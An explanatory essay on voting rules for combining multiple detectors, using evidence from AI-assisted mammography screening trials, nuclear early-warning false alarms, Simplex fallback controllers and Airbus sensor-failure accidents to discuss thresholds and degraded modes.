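In breast-cancer screening, a reader flags a mammogram that looks suspicious, and the clinic may then recall the woman for more tests. Programmes with two readers handle disagreements in three main ways. Some recall the woman if either reader flags the mammogram. Others have the readers discuss the case and try to reach a consensus. Others use *arbitration*, in which another reader or a panel decides.

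Two detectors from the running example, again assuming independent errors, miss 10 threats and produce about 97,400 false alarms if either can raise the alarm. If both must agree, they miss 190 and produce about 2,500. If a third detector decides when the first two disagree, the system misses 28 and produces about 7,240, exactly as under the 2-of-3 majority rule, because the third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. The third detector therefore has to label only about 95,000 events instead of a million.

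The clearest evidence on the either-reader rule comes from a Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), which followed 99,013 screening examinations for two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing each other's opinion, and a flag from either led to a recall. Adding the second reader raised the number of cancers detected per 1,000 examinations from 6.2 to 7.0 and the number of false positives from 23.4 to 28.7.

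The second reader found 82 more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms. That is 6.5 false alarms per extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader. Coolen and colleagues considered this trade-off acceptable. They also note that some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, since the invasive ones were more often low grade.

Both readers missed many of the same cancers, which limited the gain. The first reader found 616 of the 866 cancers that came to light by the end of the follow-up, or 71%. The second found only 82 of the remaining 250, or 33%. Many of those 250 may have been too small to see at the screening, because the total includes cancers that appeared up to two years later. A tumour that neither reader can see is much like the blind spot shared by the three detectors.

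An earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), compared several rules on the same women. It followed 106,093 examinations, each read by two radiologists and two radiographers, the staff who take the images. The radiographers gave one joint opinion.

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of all cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
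| One radiologist | 1,315 | 492 | 63.9% |
| Two radiologists, disagreements discussed | 1,448 | 528 | 68.6% |
| Two radiologists, either can recall | 1,473 | 530 | 68.8% |
| As with discussion, plus radiographers' flags after review | 1,570 | 564 | 73.2% |
| As with discussion, plus all radiographers' flags | 2,161 | 592 | 76.9% |

Discussion between the radiologists made almost no difference. It avoided 25 recalls but missed two cancers. One reason is that the decision did not have to be unanimous, so a woman was still recalled if one radiologist continued to think it necessary. The second radiologist could also see the first one's verdict, though he or she was meant to decide before looking.

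Reviewing the radiographers' flags had a larger effect. The radiographers flagged 713 mammograms that the radiologists had passed, and 64 of these women turned out to have cancer. On review, radiologists recalled 122 of the women, including 36 of those with cancer. They spared 563 women an unnecessary recall but dismissed the other 28 cancers.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) reports results for arbitration by a third reader in 249,402 Danish examinations. The first reader alone detected 63.5% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, and the second detected 67.8% with a rate of 2.0%. Combined reading with arbitration detected 74.0% with a rate of 2.2%.

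The combined decision therefore beat the first reader on both measures and found many more cancers than the second, with slightly more false alarms. It needed a third reading in only 3.0% of cases. In those cases, the arbitrators recognised 91% of the cancers but cleared only about half of the harmless cases. The arbitrators knew both earlier verdicts and most had at least ten years' experience, so theirs wasn't simply a third vote of equal quality.

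### AI as the second or third reader

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 55,581 women in Stockholm from the ScreenTrustCAD trial. Two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram independently. If any of them flagged it, two radiologists discussed the case with the AI's markings in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman. MASAI, another Swedish trial, instead used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram.

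Because all three read every mammogram, Dembrower and colleagues could work out what each combination of readers would have found:

| Readers | Cases for discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

When the AI replaced one radiologist, screening found 11 more cancers with 73 fewer recalls. This is probably because a radiologist and an AI system flag partly different mammograms, so together they catch more cancers, and the discussion then removes most of the additional false alarms. Each mammogram also needed one less reading by a radiologist, but there were 868 more discussions.

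The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists with about half the recalls, although radiologists still discussed everything it flagged. Adding a radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers but caused 680 more recalls of women without cancer, or 45 per extra cancer. A programme that uses the either-reader rule for the first stage should probably consider whether the extra reader is worth the additional recalls.

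The radiologists in the discussion knew who had flagged each case, and Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists were too ready to dismiss cases that only the AI had flagged. The trial also investigated only women whom at least one reader had flagged, so it can't show how many cancers all three readers missed.

Two more studies added AI to two human readers instead of replacing one. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) sent every AI flag to a consensus meeting at a German screening unit. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) had people in Aberdeen look again at mammograms that the AI flagged but that had not led to a recall through the normal process. The table shows what the AI added in each study.

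| Study | Women screened | Extra human reviews | Extra recalls | Extra cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues, Stockholm | 55,581 | 1,898 | 87 | 19 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | 15,356 | 861 | 149 | 10 |
| de Vries and colleagues, Aberdeen | 10,889 | 1,345 | 55 | 11 |

Reviewers did roughly 90 to 120 extra reviews for each extra cancer found. In Aberdeen, 63% of these reviews took 30 seconds or less. The number of unnecessary recalls per extra cancer varied more: it was about 4 in Stockholm and Aberdeen and 14 in Germany. The German reviewers recalled 17% of the women in the added cases, compared with 4% to 5% elsewhere. All three places used the same any-vote rule at the first stage, so much of the final balance between missed cancers and false alarms depended on how strict the reviewers were.

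Counting cancers also leaves out how dangerous they are. In Germany, all nine invasive cancers flagged only by the AI were of a lower-risk type, while the 13 cancers it missed included four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. Replacing a radiologist with the AI could therefore keep the number of detected cancers the same but miss more of those that need early treatment, though 13 cases are too few to establish this.

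*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI second reader on a larger scale, with 275,900 past cases from Britain and Hungary and equipment from four manufacturers. Several of the researchers worked for the company that made the AI. In the simulation, detection fell slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6 cancers per 1,000 in Britain and from 7.7 to 7.6 in Hungary. The recall rate stayed at 3.8% in Britain and dropped from 9.2% to 7.8% in Hungary.

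The simulation could hardly have shown a large gain in detection. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, Sharma and colleagues used the original arbitrator's decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's. If both readers had cleared a mammogram without arbitration, they always outvoted the AI. The AI flagged 111 *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings after a clear result, but only 27 of these led to a recall in the simulation. The design is close to a 2-of-3 majority vote, and it discards findings that only one member can make.

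### What arbitration buys

Simulated arbitrators can't respond to the AI's opinion, so *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used 22 real readers as arbitrators. The study used the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres to compare the original pair of human readers with a pairing of the first reader and an AI system. In the table, "before arbitration" means that a flag from either member of the pair counted as a recall.

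| Pair | Detection rate before arbitration | Detection rate after | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| One human reader and AI | 65.4% | 49.2% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The detection rates look low because they include cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which no reader could have recognised at the time. The pair with AI had a detection rate almost 10 percentage points higher than the human pair's before arbitration, but only about one point higher afterwards. For the pair with AI, arbitration removed roughly 3,900 false alarms but also about 117 correct recalls, or one correct recall for every 33 false alarms.

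The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Some of these decisions were understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the location of the cancer was known. In the other 48, it had marked at least one cancer correctly, but the arbitrators still decided against a recall.

Arbitration therefore still involves a trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. It can improve that trade-off, as it did in Denmark, because someone who may have more experience or information reviews the disputed cases. But the arbitrator still has to decide how much suspicion justifies a recall, and a stricter arbitrator will dismiss more real cancers. If the main concern is missed cancers, it is better to recall everyone flagged by either reader, provided the programme can handle the false alarms. Arbitration suits programmes that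 also aim to limit unnecessary recalls and have skilled readers available.

The labour can be manageable because arbitration concentrates it on a small share of cases. In London, using AI as the second reader increased arbitrations by 53% but cut total reading time by an estimated 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) gives similar estimates for other British data, with 60.3% more arbitration readings and 32.1% less reading time overall. Some clinics may not benefit, because some staff who are qualified for ordinary readings do not arbitrate.

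Sharma and colleagues' AI reader saved one human reading per case but raised the arbitration rate from 3.3% to 12.3%, adding 0.09 arbitrations per case. This saves time unless an arbitration takes more than about 11 times as long as a reading. If the AI is a third reader instead, it saves no readings, and every additional arbitration adds to the workload.

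## Should the voting threshold change with the threat level?

The voting threshold should fall when threats become more common and rise when acting on a false alarm would do more harm. Both adjustments follow from the likelihood-ratio threshold, which depends on how many harmless events occur per threat and how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed threat. However, only fairly large changes in these quantities affect which voting rule is best, and misleading inputs can cause a system that adjusts its own threshold to change it when it should not.

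### Two meanings of "threat level"

People use "threat level" for both the likelihood of a threat and the harm a wrong decision would do. Attacks on a bank become more likely after criminals publish stolen card numbers. A hospital may face no more attacks than a school, but an attack that gets through can do more damage.

A higher likelihood of attack always favours a lower threshold. Higher stakes can favour a lower or a higher one, because missed attacks and false alarms may both become more harmful. For example, a missed attack does more harm at a power station than at a web shop, but so does an unnecessary shutdown.

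Suppose in the running example a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms. With 999 harmless events per threat, raising the alarm is worthwhile if the likelihood ratio exceeds 999/500, or about 2. Two votes give a ratio of 34.1 and one vote gives 0.2, so the majority rule is best.

Now suppose an attack campaign makes 1 event in 50 a threat. There are then 49 harmless events per threat, so the required ratio drops to 49/500, or about 0.1. One vote is enough, so the any-vote rule is best. The table shows the combined loss per million events, with each miss counted as 500 false alarms.

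| Rule for raising the alarm | Loss if 1 event in 1,000 is a threat | Loss if 1 event in 50 is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Any vote (1-of-3) | 143,000 | 150,000 |
| Majority (2-of-3) | 21,000 | 287,000 |
| Unanimity (3-of-3) | 136,000 | 2,710,000 |

With these costs, the majority rule is best whenever threats make up between about 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 100 events. A designer therefore needs only a reliable sign that the threat level has crossed one of these limits, not a precise estimate of it.

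The calculation assumes the detectors work as well during the campaign as before it, which may be too optimistic if the attackers use a new method. If each detector caught only half of the new attacks, a single vote would have a likelihood ratio of 2.8. The any-vote rule would then be best even at 1 threat in 1,000 events.

### Separate thresholds for separate actions

Some actions do much more harm than others when the alarm that triggers them is false. Suppose an alarm can trigger the permanent erasure of a customer's files, and that doing this wrongly does ten times as much harm as missing a threat. Even if 1 event in 50 is a threat, the required likelihood ratio is 49 × 10 = 490. Only three votes out of three give a higher ratio (5,832), so the best rule is to require unanimity.

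If 1 event in 1,000 is a threat, the required ratio is 9,990 and even three votes are not enough. A unanimous vote makes it 85% likely that the event is a threat, but erasing the files is worthwhile only above 91%.

A system should therefore have separate thresholds for warnings, reversible actions and irreversible actions. The table applies the formula to one example of each, on the assumption that a false warning is one ten-thousandth as harmful as a miss.

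| Action | Cost of doing it wrongly | Best rule at 1 in 1,000 | Best rule at 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn an analyst | 1/10,000 of a miss | Any vote | Any vote |
| Hold the file for a day | 1/500 of a miss | Majority | Any vote |
| Erase the file | 10 misses | Don't act on votes alone | Unanimity |

As the threat level changes, only the threshold for the reversible action moves between the any-vote and majority rules. Erasing files on a majority of two votes would become the best rule only if more than about 23% of events were threats, so a moderate error in the estimated threat level would not lead the system to do it.

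The harm from a missed threat also depends on what the system has already done. A quarantined file can't do much damage while someone investigates, so there is less reason to erase it immediately. Taking a reversible action first therefore allows time to collect better evidence before an irreversible one.

### Redundancy that varies with risk

Events that arrive at the same time can also differ in threat level. A system can give the riskier ones more checks instead of changing the voting rule for all of them. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for mammograms, which two radiologists normally read.

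*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the group. When the software failed to process a mammogram, it received standard double reading.

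*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the number of interval cancers after two years of follow-up. This number is an important check because a cancer that the single reader overlooks may be found only between screenings.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
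|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work and almost the same number of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18. But the trial did achieve its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

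The trial had no group with tiering alone, so these results don't show what the tiering achieved on its own. The same AI also marked suspicious findings on mammograms that scored 8 or more, and the radiologists could see the scores while reading. The extra detections probably came mainly from these marks and scores, because removing the second reader from most mammograms saves work but is unlikely to find more cancers by itself.

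The trial also used something close to a moving threshold. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores so that they would be slower to recall women when cancer was unlikely and quicker when it was likely. Radiologists were supposed to recall everyone in the AI's extra-high-risk group, about 1.2% of women, except for obvious false alarms. They still used their own judgement and recalled only 38.9% of the group.

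Using one AI for all these purposes creates a possible common-cause failure. If it fails to recognise a cancer, the mammogram gets a low score and no marks, and is read by only one radiologist, who has reason to expect nothing. The interval-cancer result suggests that this did not cancel out the benefits overall, but it could still matter for particular kinds of cancer. AI-supported screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, compared with 40 under standard reading, though a difference this small may be chance.

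Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) rated the certainty of the trial's evidence on cancer detection as moderate in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Italy's guideline panel now suggests using AI to decide whether one or two readers examine each mammogram, according to Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026) in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

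### Nuclear early warning

In nuclear early warning, a missed attack and a mistaken launch could both be catastrophic. The American and Soviet militaries each managed these risks partly by requiring different levels of evidence for different actions.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes missile-warning rules that US Strategic Command issued in 2011 and may since have changed. For missiles aimed at forces within a region, the rules prioritize speed and allow more false reports, because flight times are short and troops need time to react. Warnings of an attack on North America must be unambiguous, because they could lead to a nuclear response. The same satellites supply both kinds of warning, so the military can apply two thresholds to data from the same sensors.

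*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the Soviet Union separated preparation from launch. In peacetime, its missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leadership could issue a preliminary command that made it possible to transmit such an order. The launch order would normally wait until sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig writes that the threshold for the preliminary command was "not prohibitively high", which made sense because the command did not launch anything.

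### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, the live displays at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from test software that had somehow reached the operational system. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts how an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling President Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Kimball (2019) gives a different date for the calls, June 1980.

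On 3 June 1980, a NORAD computer began inserting the digit 2 into routine messages that should have reported 000 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, and the airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although engineers couldn't reproduce the failure in tests. Three days later the computer produced nearly the same false warning, and some bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

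Time later reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had warned Carter to expect more false alerts but assured him that ambiguous computer data would not lead to any "irretrievable actions". The threshold for using weapons was thus much higher than the low threshold for starting engines.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. The satellite images did not confirm the launches, a surprise attack seemed unlikely, and a real one would have involved far more missiles. Petrov also had reason to doubt the system because it had only recently entered service.

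Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", because higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. Even if they hadn't, the most they were likely to do was issue the preliminary command.

### Confirmation from a different kind of sensor

Early-warning systems traditionally use both satellites and radar to detect an attack, a practice called *dual phenomenology*. Satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust at launch, while radar detects the missile in flight, according to RAND, an American research organisation. A natural event that resembles exhaust is unlikely to produce a matching radar track. The Jamestown Foundation says the US military requires confirmation from two different sources before it launches a retaliatory strike.

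The running example shows why this can help more than another vote from a similar detector. Three votes have a likelihood ratio of 5,832 only if false alarms are independent. If 2% of harmless events trigger all three detectors for a shared reason, the ratio falls to about 36, below the 490 needed to justify erasing a file when 1 event in 50 is a threat.

Suppose the company adds a fourth detector that is no more accurate than the others but works on a different principle, so the shared cause doesn't affect it. If all four vote for the alarm, the ratio rises by a factor of 18 to about 655, which is enough. However, requiring all four votes lowers the detection rate from 73% to 66%.

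Adding a different kind of sensor can't prevent errors that arise downstream of the sensors. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from the computers that processed and displayed warnings. This resembles a failure in the component that combines votes from a panel of AI models. The Soviet Union had a similar incident in January 1978, when a radar commander ran a computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The simulated attack reached every higher command centre before an army command post cancelled the alarm.

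In the American cases, officials could check the original sensor data. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how they did so in 1980 and found that no missiles had been launched. Operators of a multi-model system likewise need to be able to see each detector's output without relying on the voter or its display.

### When the threat estimate is wrong

A threshold that depends on the threat level is only as reliable as the estimate of that level. Petrov's reasoning relied partly on his belief that an attack was unlikely. In a severe crisis, another officer might have been less sure of that and treated the same signal as real.

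The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argues, according to the National Security Archive, that nervous officials might have launched bombers or done worse if the American false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Alert measures can also raise the threat level. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, a US defence official would not rule out a chain reaction.

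Attackers could manipulate an automatic threat estimate in either direction. They could flood a system with obvious, low-value attacks until it switches to the any-vote rule, then hide the real attack among roughly 140,000 false alarms per million events. Or they could hold off until the estimate drops below 1 in 17,000, when the formula switches the system to unanimity and it misses 27% of threats. A designer can limit both risks by restricting how far the estimate can move the threshold. For example, a reversible action could require at most two votes, however low the estimate falls.

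If the system estimates the threat level from its own alarms, it can mistake a detector fault for a rise in threats. In the running example, the majority rule normally raises about 8,200 alarms per million events. If threats rose to 1 in 50 events, it would raise about 26,500. But a faulty software update that increased each detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to 9.5% would produce almost the same number with no change in the threats. If the system responded by switching to the any-vote rule, its false alarms would rise from about 25,000 to 259,000 per million events, and it might then estimate an even higher threat level.

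The estimate should therefore come from information that doesn't depend on the detectors. Investigators could fully check a random sample of events, or the company could use confirmed attacks reported by similar companies. This information arrives more slowly, but the delay may be acceptable for a system whose best voting rule changes only at threat levels of 1 in 100 and 1 in 17,000.

Random variation is another difficulty. If threats make up 1 in 100 events, a fully checked sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them, but chance can easily move the count between 80 and 120. A system that changed its rule at exactly 1 in 100 would therefore switch back and forth even if the true rate stayed the same, and its operators would struggle to keep track of what an alarm meant.

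The usual remedy is to set separate levels for entering and leaving an alert state, as a thermostat switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. The system could adopt the any-vote rule when the estimate rises above 1 in 80, and return to the majority rule only when it falls below 1 in 125. Switching late does little harm because the two rules perform almost equally well near the switching point. Between these levels, using the worse rule increases the expected loss by at most about a quarter.

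Alert states also need time limits, because people may forget to end them. If the any-vote rule remains in place after threats fall back to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is almost seven times as high as under the majority rule. An alert could expire after a day unless someone renews it based on new evidence.

Finally, the system should log every change of threshold, with the reason and the person who approved it, so that investigators can tell which rule applied to a given event. US Strategic Command's instruction requires review boards to control changes to warning procedures, but Hayes notes that it also lets a site commander relax one safeguard during a crisis. In peacetime, an operator must take two actions to send a regional missile warning, which reduces accidental releases. In a crisis, the commander may allow a single action. This saves time, but it removes a protection against mistakes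 when a false report could do the most harm. For irreversible actions, it is safer to speed up the search for confirmation as the threat level rises than to require less confirmation.

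## What should the system do when a model fails?

The system should detect the failure, stop counting the failed model's votes, choose a new voting rule for the remaining models, and enter a degraded mode that its designers have already tested. The failed model should vote again only after it passes a test. Detecting the failure is often the hardest step, because a failed model may keep sending answers.

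### Noticing the failure

A model can crash, answer too slowly, get stuck on one answer, or become less accurate without any outward sign.

| Failure | What the voter receives | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | An error message, or nothing | Timeouts and error codes |
| Slow answers | Labels that arrive after the decision is due | The share of answers that miss the time limit |
| Stuck output | The same label for every event, on time | How often the detector flags events; test cases with known answers |
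| Quiet loss of accuracy | Plausible labels, more of them wrong | Test cases with known answers; drift measures; persistent disagreement with other detectors |

A slow model is harder to judge than one that has stopped responding, because some of its answers still arrive in time. The designer has to decide what share of answers must be late before the model counts as failed. The tianpan.co blog post *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now* calls this kind of slowdown a brownout and warns that simply retrying the failed requests makes it worse.

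In the running example, counting a detector's flags makes it easy to tell within a few hundred events if it is stuck on "harmless". A healthy detector flags about 5.1% of events, so the chance that it flags none of 500 in a row is about 1 in 200 billion.

The same count won't reveal that a detector has started missing more threats, because threats are too rare to change the total noticeably. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 50% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the detector would flag 50,450 events per million instead of 50,850.

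Comparing the detectors with each other works better. If their errors are independent, two healthy detectors both flag about 3,308 events per million. A healthy third detector also flags about 854 of these, while a degraded one flags only about 530. Measuring this difference requires no labelled events. But the comparison fails if a new kind of attack evades all three detectors, because they then agree. It also can't show which detector is wrong, since a detector will also disagree with the others if it is the only one to catch a new attack.

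Test cases with known answers can settle that question. A hundred known threats are plenty to distinguish a 90% detection rate from 50%. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 360, if the operators accept a 5% chance of suspecting a healthy detector and a 10% chance of missing the drop. These cases cover only known attacks. Drift measures, which compare incoming events with the training data, can show that events have become unfamiliar, but not whether the labels are wrong.

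Language-model services can degrade silently too. In August and September 2025, three overlapping infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models, according to tianpan.co. The service returned success codes throughout.

### Excluding the model and resetting the vote

The voter needs a signal that a detector is missing. If it counts a missing answer as a vote for "harmless", a 2-of-3 rule needs flags from both remaining detectors, which makes it a 2-of-2 rule. A detector stuck on "harmless" has the same effect. One stuck on "threat" turns 2-of-3 into 1-of-2, because a flag from either of the other two detectors is then enough to raise the alarm.

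The last column below counts a miss as 500 false alarms.

| Working detectors and rule | Detection rate | Threats missed | False alarms | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 28 | about 7,240 | 21,000 |
| Two, 1-of-2 | 99% | 10 | about 97,400 | 102,000 |
| Two, 2-of-2 | 81% | 190 | about 2,500 | 97,500 |
| One | 90% | 100 | 49,950 | 100,000 |

Operators would soon notice a detector stuck on "threat", because alarms rise from about 8,200 to 98,400 per million events. A detector stuck on "harmless" cuts alarms to about 3,300. Operators might take that drop to mean there are fewer threats, even though the system now misses almost seven times as many as before.

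If the system registers a detector's failure, it can choose a voting rule for the remaining two. Moving from 2-of-2 to 1-of-2 catches 180 more threats and adds about 94,900 false alarms, or 527 for each extra threat. The 1-of-2 rule is therefore better only if a miss is worse than 527 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, the combined harm from misses and false alarms under either rule is more than four times that of the full panel, and not much different from that of one detector alone. A three-detector voting system therefore doesn't degrade very gracefully by itself.

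A fairly weak spare can recover most of the performance lost when a model fails. Suppose the company keeps a cheap detector on standby, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and uses it only for the roughly 95,000 events on which the other two disagree. If its errors are independent of theirs, the system misses 46 threats and produces about 12,000 false alarms, for a combined loss of about 35,000.

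A voter that uses the Chair–Varshney rule adjusts automatically when a detector is missing. The missing detector adds nothing to the total, the threshold stays the same, and with these costs the result is the 2-of-2 rule. This is correct only if the detector's absence is unrelated to the event. An attacker might send a file so large that one detector times out, and then the missing label is itself a reason for suspicion. Holding such a file would be safer than letting the remaining detectors decide as usual. According to Abdelkader and colleagues, how learned voters should handle missing reports is still a research question.

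### A simpler controller in reserve

If too few models are left for a useful vote, control can pass to something simpler. The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first developed to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

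- A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, that comes with no guarantee of safety.
- A safe controller, simple enough for engineers to verify.
- A monitor that decides which of them is in charge.

The safe controller can do a simpler job than the learned controller, which keeps it feasible to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that it only has to keep the system safe, or bring it back to safety, within conditions that engineers have checked. For example, a learned controller might find a drone a landing place among people and obstacles, while the safe controller can only stop and hover.

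The monitor has to switch early enough for the safe controller to succeed. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the switch takes half a second, the drone travels another 5 metres before it starts braking. A monitor that waits until an obstacle is 12 metres away acts too late, even if both controllers then work perfectly.

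An overcautious monitor reduces performance by switching to the safe controller too early. *Neural Simplex*, a version of Simplex for neural-network controllers, lets the safe controller pass limited information to the network to reduce unnecessary switches, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a distributed version in which every agent has its own monitor. Proving safety is much harder in that version, because safety depends on how the agents affect each other as well as on each agent's decisions.

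Simplex works less well for threat screening than for drones. A drone can measure its distance from an obstacle, but no instrument measures how many threats a screening system is missing. The safe controller could simply be a rule that holds every file not on an approved list. The monitor would be the weak part because it has to rely on indirect signs like flag counts and test cases.

### Control laws and safe stops

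Fly-by-wire aircraft degrade more gradually. Their computers use a set of rules, called a *control law*, to translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. On the Airbus A320 family, *normal law* includes automatic protections, for instance against raising the nose so far that the wings stall. *Alternate law* keeps some of these protections, and *direct law* keeps none.

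The step depends on what still works. According to *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, documentation from the flight-simulator project FlyByWire Simulations, normal law continues after any single failure. In the Flight Safety Foundation's examples, losing two air data computers leads to alternate law, and losing all three leads to direct law. If all electrical power fails, the pilots still have a mechanical trim wheel and rudder pedals. Each step removes functions the aircraft can no longer support and leaves more work to the pilots.

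Because a driverless car has no pilot to take over, its fallback is a *minimal-risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash when the trip can't continue. Reaching that state requires brakes, steering and some working sensors, so the redundant systems have to keep working until the car has stopped, whether or not a remote operator can help.

A self-driving car also has to choose the right kind of stop. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been sensible. The car therefore pulled over instead of staying where it was, dragging her about 20 feet.

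### Two frozen sensors

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking its systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its three *angle-of-attack sensors*, small vanes that measure the angle of the oncoming air. In *Hands across the sea*, French investigators David and Sartorius (2011) explain that water inside two of the sensors froze during the flight and blocked both at the same value.

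The aircraft's monitoring didn't warn the crew, because the two sensors had stopped at almost the same time and their readings agreed. One cross-check did find a discrepancy between two estimates of the aircraft's weight, one based on the angle of attack and the other on takeoff weight and fuel burned. The aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it, according to the official report's findings, which Albright reproduces.

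The crew then slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the stall protection, which the blocked sensors had disabled. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning, but the protection never activated.

The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. Ten seconds after the warning, the aircraft switched to direct law. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this happened because the aircraft was rolling and pitching so much that its airspeed readings diverged, which the flight control system treated as a failure of all three air data computers. The system therefore never isolated the two bad sensors or relied on the good one.

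While the aircraft was slowing down, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to its full nose-up position. Direct law has no automatic trim, so the stabiliser stayed there. A message to trim by hand appeared, but none of the pilots reacted. With full thrust also pushing the nose up, the captain couldn't bring it down. The recordings stopped 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

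Airbus had defined direct law in advance as a degraded mode, but it still contributed to the loss of control. The stabiliser stayed in the dangerous position where normal law had left it, and the pilots had a new task in the middle of an emergency. The investigators recommended a safety study on improving the warnings crews get when the control law changes, or training crews to recognise the change and its immediate consequences. An AI system that hands over to a fallback also leaves things unresolved, such as half-finished actions, and its designers need to decide who or what deals with them.

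A later incident shows how a voting system can exclude the only working sensor. *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), covers an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao in November 2014. The aircraft's computers compared each sensor's reading with the average of all three and rejected any sensor that deviated too far. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this check, the computers used only those two in later calculations.

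Sensors 1 and 2 both froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb. The angle at which the stall protection intervenes gets lower as the aircraft flies faster. When it fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen readings, the system treated the nose as too high and pushed it down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the crew stopped the descent. During this time the computers rejected sensor 3, which was working.

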